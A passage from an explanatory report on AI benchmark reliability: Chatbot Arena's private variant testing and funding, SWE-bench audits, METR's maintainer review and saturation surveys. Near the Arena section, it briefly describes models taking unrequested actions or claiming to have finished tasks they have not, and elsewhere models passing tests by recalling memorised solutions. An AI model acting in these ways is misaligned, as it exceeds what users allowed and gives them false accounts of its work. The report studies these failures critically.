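| 10 | 1.5 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

If the variants really differ, most of the winner's lead reflects voters' preference for it. Luck adds only a few points, because the real differences are larger than the random ones.

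This explains much of the dispute over how far private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but report inconsistent results, about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that such figures depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points for identical variants after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

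The operators add in *Feedback on Figure 7* that choosing the better of two different models is not a distortion, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. They also point out that any advantage from luck shrinks as new votes come in. If the best of 27 identical variants starts 13 points too high and then gets another 3,000 votes, the excess falls to about 6 points.

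LMArena has the stronger argument about the accuracy of published scores, but private testing still matters for comparisons between developers. In the example with differing variants, a company that can test 27 and publish the best will be about 40 points ahead of an equally skilled company that has to submit one untested. The published variant is also the one voters like best, which may not be the most accurate or the most useful at work.

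Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the live site. They submitted the same model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the scores of the two identical models agree because their margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap. That is correct, but a developer who may withdraw the lower score can still gain four places by chance.

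LMArena also denied secretly favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, so the earlier rules can't have made this very clear. Singh and colleagues found no unreleased models from academic laboratories.

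### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. According to the conference summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with the 27 private variants then made one model public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard. The second-place model, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what they expected from developers. The operators released more than 2,000 of the battles for public inspection, added the downloadable version to the site and announced stricter rules.

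The score was a sound measure of how much voters liked the experimental model. The mistake was to treat it as evidence about a different model with nearly the same name. No statistical correction can fix this, because none of the votes involved that second model.

### Who gets the battles and the data

The site chooses which models to pair, so it also decides how many votes and prompts each developer gets. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7% and another 41 with fully open-source licences received 8.9%. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about what counts as open, since the two groups of open models together received 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

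Their figures for single days are weaker evidence. On the busiest day recorded for each developer, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. But OpenAI's 34% comes from a sample of only 100 battles on 28 February 2025. Picking the highest of many small samples also inflates the figure by luck, just as picking the best of many variants does. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

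More battles give a developer more prompts to learn from. Companies that connect their own models to the site see every prompt those models receive, whereas other developers could request only 20% of the data involving theirs. Some prompts also repeat, even though the test is live. In conversations that the site sent to Cohere, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

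To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, replacing part of the usual training data with battles from the site. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
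|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%, but scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge, did not improve. This is another case of training on the test task, as when training on word problems raised GSM8K scores. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by an LLM judge rather than human votes, so the 112% gain is not evidence about Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's. However, most of the models behind that correlation hadn't trained for the test in this way, and it may not hold for models that have. The experiment makes it plausible that the data gives an advantage on Chatbot Arena, but the size of that advantage with human voters is unknown.

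The site also stops showing older models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost disappeared from battles by spring 2025, although an official list of retired models named only 47. Retiring models can distort the ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian would have gained from this change, but its rating still reflects the earlier mix.

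In a simulation with four models and two types of task, the researchers gradually shifted the battles from one type to the other. Retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. They had given the models extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second), so the real effect is probably smaller. Even so, a comparison between a 2024 model and a 2026 model depends on a long chain of other models and on the assumption that voters' questions stayed much the same.

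### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) examines how much the top of such a ranking depends on individual votes. The method estimates which votes most affect the order of two models. It then removes a tiny share of them, recalculates all the ratings and checks whether a different model enters the top group. As the title indicates, removing a handful of votes can be enough to change which models are in that group.

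This is less surprising given how few votes separate closely ranked models. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a one-point lead corresponds to about four extra wins, and removing nine of the leader's wins would erase it. The lead is also much smaller than the standard error of 6.3 points, so a careful reader would already have treated the two models as tied.

The finding is still useful alongside the margin of error, which accounts for chance differences in who votes but not for careless or dishonest votes. Several studies have found that people who want a certain model to win can influence the rankings, and the site uses bot detection and voting limits to prevent this. If first place depends on a few votes out of many thousands, a small number of bad ones may be enough to decide it, while a lead of 50 points is far safer.

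### From research project to company

The ranked companies have had financial ties to the project since its early days. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that described the platform, acknowledges sponsorship from the investment firm a16z and support from Google and Microsoft, among others. In September 2025 the operators began selling evaluations based on user feedback. Arena's *FAQ* lists businesses, model laboratories and software developers as customers.

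*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was $30 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paid evaluation service had brought that revenue to $100 million by June. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

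Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analysis for investors, notes that the same laboratories pay Arena for private tests and compete on its public leaderboard. There is no evidence that payment has changed a rating, and Arena would lose its main asset if that happened. But Arena has a reason to keep rules its customers like, including the one that allows private testing.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test as many variants under code names as the system can handle. Developers receive the results privately and can withdraw a variant at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and limit each developer to perhaps three variants. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model.

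Other rules have become stricter:

- If a developer tested a model in private and then released it, its score counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on it since the release.
- A developer who wants a score at launch, before the model is available elsewhere, must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they turn out to differ.
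- Once the test of a released model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.
- Arena keeps a public list of retired models, which it began in June 2025.

A model can enter the leaderboard after 1,000 votes, though Arena says it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would start about 22 points too high. It is therefore better not to rely on a model's score until its preliminary label is gone.

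Some of the rules are less clear than they were. In its 2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that outsiders could reproduce it. The current rules mention only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". The software is public, but outsiders also need the votes to check a ranking. The April 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), also allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. These instructions can change the style of every answer. The current rules no longer contain the sentence that allowed developers to choose them.

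### What voters can judge

Researchers accused the site of letting companies tune their models to it. The operators replied, according to The Decoder, that it is a good thing if private testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. This is right if the score is supposed to measure how much visitors like the answers. But a model can raise its score by learning to please voters without reasoning better or being right more often, so the argument doesn't hold if the score is supposed to measure those abilities.

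Votes are good evidence about qualities that a reader can see. Someone who asks for a wedding speech knows whether it is funny and fits the couple, and no answer key could replace that judgement. The questions are also more varied and realistic than exam questions, and the voters are the people who asked them.

Votes are much weaker evidence of factual accuracy. A visitor who asks about a drug's side effects usually doesn't know the answer, and may choose the reply that sounds more thorough. Readers of translations had the same difficulty when they couldn't check the source. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes that rankings of this kind reward perceived helpfulness and do little to ensure accuracy, honesty and safety.

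The voters also aren't a representative sample of all users. Arena's data doesn't identify them, and one person may vote many times. According to Singh and colleagues, voters tend to be software developers. A released set of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most questions about long documents. A company that wants to summarise contracts would learn more from having its own lawyers vote on summaries of its own contracts.

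The votes can't easily show how far models have progressed, either, because ratings measure only differences between models and voters' expectations change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studies these expectations using models that stayed the same for many months. It finds that people's standards have risen, so an answer that impressed voters in 2023 may not impress them in 2026.

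Arena has started to measure some of what votes don't capture. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the October funding, describes a new ranking for alignment, which here means whether a model behaves as its user intends. It covers whether models take actions that nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished a task when they haven't. A voter comparing two finished answers would often miss such faults, especially when a model has written code and reports that it works. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary list, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth.

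## SWE-bench: software tests as graders

Running the code in a chatbot's reply can show whether it works, which a voter can't tell from the reply alone. Programmers check code this way every day with tests, short programs that run part of a piece of software and report a failure if the result is wrong. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, uses such tests to grade language models on repairs to real software. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, became a regular part of model launches, sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI.

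### From bug report to test item

The items come from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone who finds a bug opens an issue, a written description of the problem. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change into the software.

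One issue in the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). In the benchmark, the model gets the text of this issue and the project's code from before the repair, and it writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the benchmark grades the patch by running tests that the model can't see. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. In this item, they check that `kernS` now returns the right expression. The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the repair, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else. An item counts as solved only if all the tests pass.

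The `kernS` test is fair because any correct repair will pass it. But developers write such tests to check one particular repair they already have. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, a function ignores its `copy` setting. One reasonable fix would be to make the setting work, but the developers decided to retire it. Their test requires a warning with the exact wording they agreed on in a discussion that isn't shown to the model. Solving the problem as the issue describes it therefore can't pass the test.

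### Choosing 500 problems out of 1,699

To remove such items, OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers independently rated each problem for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. The review excluded 68.3% of the problems in total. OpenAI built the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random.

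Most of the tasks are small repairs. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can fix well-described bugs in popular Python libraries than that it can design or build software.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had more easy problems, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed many impossible ones. OpenAI warned even then that models had probably seen some of the problems in training, since all came from public websites.

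The harness affects scores as much on SWE-bench as on MMLU. On another subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the problems with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when the group upgraded its harness in February 2026.

### The audit of the hardest items

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flawed problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these problems.

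In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow, meaning they depended on details of the human solution that a correct patch need not share. In one problem, `pyreverse`, a tool that draws diagrams of code, had to be changed to show the types that programmers have declared. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which is not mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

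In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, covering things the description left out. A SymPy pull request fixed three faults in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the benchmark item describes only one of them, a missing solution to an equation. Models often fixed that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If models could solve these only by luck, the noise ceiling would be 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the best score of the time. A model that scored 80.9% without passing any of the flawed problems would have solved about 97% of the other 418. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model that scored 80.9% and passed 31 of the 82 would have solved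 only about 89% of the others. The remaining room for improvement was small in either case, but its size depends on how many flawed problems models pass.

The audit left out the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently. The tests for those problems can be passed, though they may be too easy. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's items contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

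### Repairs that models remembered

A model can pass a flawed item if it learned the human solution in training. One item from Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on this item, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a setting had perhaps been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", two later versions of Django. Developers who train models on public code can hardly avoid this kind of contamination, because the repaired code is part of every later version of the software.

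OpenAI then tested systematically whether models could recall benchmark items. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each item, and up to 15 turns to elicit the same information from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given an item number and part of a sentence, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition that a Django developer had added to the login code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. Given only an item number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected pattern for valid usernames.

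These examples leave little doubt that all three models had trained on some of the solutions. It is less clear how much this raised their scores. OpenAI says that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, but gives no figures. Ordinary tests also don't involve coaxing a model in this way. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to the problems in training therefore goes further than the published evidence. A set of new problems of equal difficulty, like the one Scale AI commissioned for GSM8K, would have tested that conclusion directly.

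### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and withdrawn

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited Pro too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which Ganhotra dates to July 2026.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then checked the flagged tasks. In one, AI agents inspected each task, ran its tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation five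 months after making it.

As in SWE-bench Verified, some tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements that the tests enforced. Others had misleading instructions, or tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the other 445.

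The faults can't account for the whole rise in scores. Even if the best early model had passed none of the 249 broken tasks and the best later one had passed all of them, that would explain only 34 of the 57 points. The other 23 would have to come from tasks that the reviewers had not found broken. Models may also have recalled solutions in some of these later successes. However, OpenAI found that cases of recall were fewer and milder on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and that no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word.

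### Scores above the share of sound items

By June 2026, scores on both benchmarks had passed the level that a model could reach by solving only the sound items. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. From these scores and the audits, one can work out how many flawed items the model must have passed, even if it solved every sound one:

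| Benchmark and audit | Flawed items | Sound items | Score of Mythos 5 | Minimum share of flawed items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, February 2026 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 95.5% | 73% |
| Pro, agent-assisted review | 27.4% | 72.6% | 80.3% | 28% |
| Pro, engineers' review | 34.1% | 65.9% | 80.3% | 42% |

Recall is an obvious possible explanation, especially for the 73%, but a capable model can also pass a flawed item without having seen the solution. The file that the `pyreverse` tests check already contained a function called `get_visibility`, so a programmer who follows the project's naming conventions might well choose the name `get_annotation`. A thorough repair of `nthroot_mod` might fix all three faults. OpenAI's reviewers called such items "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model much stronger than o3 might be able to solve some of them.

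Unlike overly strict tests, lax tests raise scores by accepting wrong answers. They explain only part of the excess on SWE-Bench Pro. If Mythos 5 had passed every sound task and every task whose main fault, according to the engineers' review, was lax tests, it would have scored 75.3%.

A model could also look up the answer if the harness allowed it. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the issue, since that part contains the human solution. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers would have to read the model's reasoning on the flawed items.

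### What maintainers would merge

Passing the tests doesn't mean that a project's maintainers would accept the code. In March 2026, the research organisation METR published a study in which four active maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. The patches were for 95 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified, and most had passed the benchmark's tests. Five models wrote them, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

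The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

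With 47 patches, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error figures don't include. The adjusted score in the example could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%. The size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests, but a gap remains anywhere in that range.

Some patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked, but the maintainers objected to their style or to departures from the project's standards. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so the tests may also give a misleading comparison between companies. The results changed little when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

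It is much less clear whether the gap is growing, and METR itself calls the evidence weak. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), but this difference is not significant at the 5% level. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the trend went the other way.

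METR concludes that a score of 60% should not lead anyone to expect a model to resolve 60% of real issues unaided, but it doesn't claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after comments from maintainers. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now well behind the frontier.

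### Tests that err in both directions

OpenAI's February audit suggested that SWE-bench Verified's tests are too strict, while METR's study suggested they are too lenient. Both can be right because they examined different samples. OpenAI started with problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, where an overly strict test is a likely cause. METR's main analysis covered only patches that had passed the tests, so the only grading errors it could find were patches that should have failed.

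METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's review. A model that solves half of SWE-bench Verified fails 250 items, and up to 82 of these, about a third, could be ones that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed. At that rate, METR might have found valid patches for nine of the 27 issues rather than one.

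The check was small, and METR did not choose the patches at random. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be bad for other reasons, so counting unfair tests will give a higher figure than counting good patches that failed. If OpenAI's figure is closer to the truth, METR's gap is somewhat too large, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. But suppose that models had written working patches for all 82 flawed items, that every one of these patches had failed the tests, and that maintainers would have accepted about half of them on the adjusted scale. The maintainers' scores would then rise by about 8 points, leaving a gap of 16.

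Other researchers have confirmed that wrong patches can pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the harness runs only the test files the human developers changed, which may not cover everything a model's patch affects. In one SymPy item, a generated patch passed although it handled an error differently from the correct human patch. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds that tests can run the relevant code but check its results too superficially.

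*SWE-Proof* (2026) used an automated auditor to write new tests for model patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The auditor looked for tests that the human patch passed and the model's patch failed, and it found one for 26.8% of the model patches. This is strong evidence that the original tests are incomplete, but 26.8% may overstate the share of wrong patches, since two programs can behave differently in an unusual case without either being wrong.

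The company Datacurve audited SWE-Bench Pro for both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, collected attempts from ten model configurations and had an LLM judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. The tests had passed 8.5% of the wrong patches and failed 24% of the correct ones. At those rates, a model that wrote correct patches for 60% of the tasks would score 49% and one that did so for 90% would score 69%, which would shrink a real difference of 30 points to 20.

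### The auditor as competitor

OpenAI sells models that compete on the benchmarks it audits. When it withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, its rival Anthropic was ahead of it on the benchmark. In R&D World's June table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, more than 21 points behind Mythos 5 and also behind three other Anthropic models. In the February audit, OpenAI chose which items to examine based on its own model's failures, so removing the flawed ones would tend to help that model more than a rival that had failed on different items.

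OpenAI had also helped create SWE-bench Verified and publicly endorsed SWE-Bench Pro, so both audits amounted to admitting a mistake, which was against its interests. Datacurve's findings on strict and lax tests support the same conclusion, though Datacurve makes a competing benchmark. The claim that faults are widespread is therefore well supported. The exact percentages are harder to trust because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks. Nobody else can check those verdicts or recalculate the companies' scores without the broken items.

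Ganhotra also notes that developers kept reporting scores they had reason to doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a SWE-Bench Pro score with a note about evidence of memorisation. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and Pro.

### The coding benchmarks of late 2026

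SWE-bench has since disappeared from the main tables. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports coding scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE, FrontierCode 1.1, an index that combines several tests, and an internal set of database tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, reports scores on FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2.

Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for agents working through a computer's command line, has the most informative public audit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. In one task, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different dialect (Terminal-Bench, 2026). After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The audit doesn't cover the current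 version, Terminal-Bench 4.0. For that version, the maintainers repaired more tasks, removed those that had become too easy, and adjusted the time and computing power allowed, which reduced failures caused by time limits.

Epoch AI describes Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, as 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 projects, with handwritten tests that check what the software does rather than how the programmer built it. This design should reduce both contamination and unfair failures. In Datacurve's own audit, the tests passed 0.3% of wrong patches and failed 1.1% of correct ones, but the audit covered only 30 tasks and used a language model as the judge. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside check, confirmed for only one of the 113 tasks that the solution was not already public.

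FrontierCode is a direct response to METR's finding. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and defined what they would merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit how much code a patch may change, or have a language model judge its quality. A patch that fails any essential criterion gets zero. In one task, the model had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. The user would see the same text, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. The patch failed because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

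Such criteria bring back the subjectivity that tests were supposed to remove. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a benchmark built on one maintainer's standards may partly measure agreement with that person. The instructions given to a model also matter more. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to aim for "clean, mergeable code" in this test and gave it advice on following a project's conventions. It says it did not tune these instructions for the benchmark and that they resemble those in its coding product. Astra scored 53.3% on the main set and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so a small effect from the instructions could decide which came first.

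FrontierCode's maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin and ranks its own model, SWE-2, alongside its competitors'. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares scores on the old version with those on a new one, which has larger tasks from more projects and stricter criteria:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
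| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

Cognition's model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last among these six. The company deserves credit for publishing this result. SWE-2 may perform poorly on larger tasks, or it may have been fitted too closely to the older version during development, but the scores can't show which.

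Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, although elsewhere they apply the same figure only to wrong patches that pass. They keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, which also prevents outsiders from checking the figure. There appears to be no public independent audit of FrontierCode or FrontierSWE comparable to the one of Terminal-Bench, and the companies' internal tests are even harder to assess. Ganhotra wants developers to publish an audit record with every score, including those from internal benchmarks. Whoever runs a private benchmark could meet much of this demand by letting an outside reviewer inspect the tasks in confidence and publish the error rates.

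## What studies of many benchmarks show

Researchers have found serious faults in SNLI, GLUE, MMLU, GSM8K and SWE-bench. But they look hardest for faults in famous benchmarks, so these five may not be representative of the hundreds of others. Two large surveys help show whether similar faults are common elsewhere, one of benchmarks that developers cite when they announce models and the other of benchmarks that researchers present at conferences.

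### Tests on which the leaders tie

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks. They started from 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by major developers, kept suitable ones that at least five reports had used, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. They found documented problems, including contamination, wrong answers and ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60. The 60 include GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, the WMT translation tests, MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam, GSM8K and SWE-bench. Even if all eight of these have documented problems, so do 32 of the other 52. The benchmarks with problems were older on average (about 52 months against 31), perhaps because critics had more time to examine them or because newer ones are better made.

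The study mainly examines saturation, which requires the top models to tie near the maximum attainable score. If they tie at a lower score, Akhtar and colleagues say the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may lead to clear differences in scores again.

To measure saturation, they take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅ and compare the gap with the error to expect from a test of limited size:

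S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE and SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n′]

If the gap is small compared with the standard error SE, then R is near 0 and the index S is near 1. Unusually, n′ is the square root of the number of items n. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and if they had used n itself, the largest benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

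Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%. The index then depends on the size of the test as follows:

| Items in the test | n′ (square root) | Index with n′ | Index with the true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.000000001 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.52 | practically 0 |

Akhtar and colleagues classify saturation scores of 0.7 or more as high and 0.9 or more as very high, so the 10,000-item test counts as highly saturated. But the best model answered 200 more items correctly than the fifth-best. That gap is 4.5 standard errors when calculated with the test's true size, and would almost never occur by chance.

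By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Using a test's true size always lowers the index, so it could only reduce these counts. When the researchers tried it, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, although their ranking by saturation changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The study's ranking is therefore more reliable than its count of saturated benchmarks. Wrong answer keys and differences between harnesses also blur comparisons and don't shrink as a test grows, which is some reason to discount large tests but doesn't justify using a square root in particular.

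The formula also leaves out half of the definition. It has no term for the highest attainable score because the researchers use the best observed score instead, and the top model on every benchmark has already reached that. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, got an index of 0.99 although its top models scored only about 79%. A high index therefore means that the top models have similar scores, and only the scores themselves show whether there is room for improvement.

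Some of the findings about causes are weaker than they look:

- **Age.** About 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age was among the most consistent predictors in an analysis that considered many properties together.
- **Size.** Larger tests were less saturated. The formula partly guarantees this, as the table shows, because the same two scores yield a lower index on a larger test.
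- **Secrecy.** Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. But only four of the 60 were private, far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

Benchmarks with open-ended questions did no better than multiple-choice benchmarks. This comparison is more informative because each group has about 30 benchmarks and the groups do not differ significantly in age.

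Saturation isn't a fault if models have mastered the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five problems. They may have mastered this kind of problem, but the researchers also list the test as contaminated.

### How researchers build new benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined less famous tests in their review of 445 benchmarks. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they answered a list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, where its items came from, how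 it scored answers and what its makers claimed.

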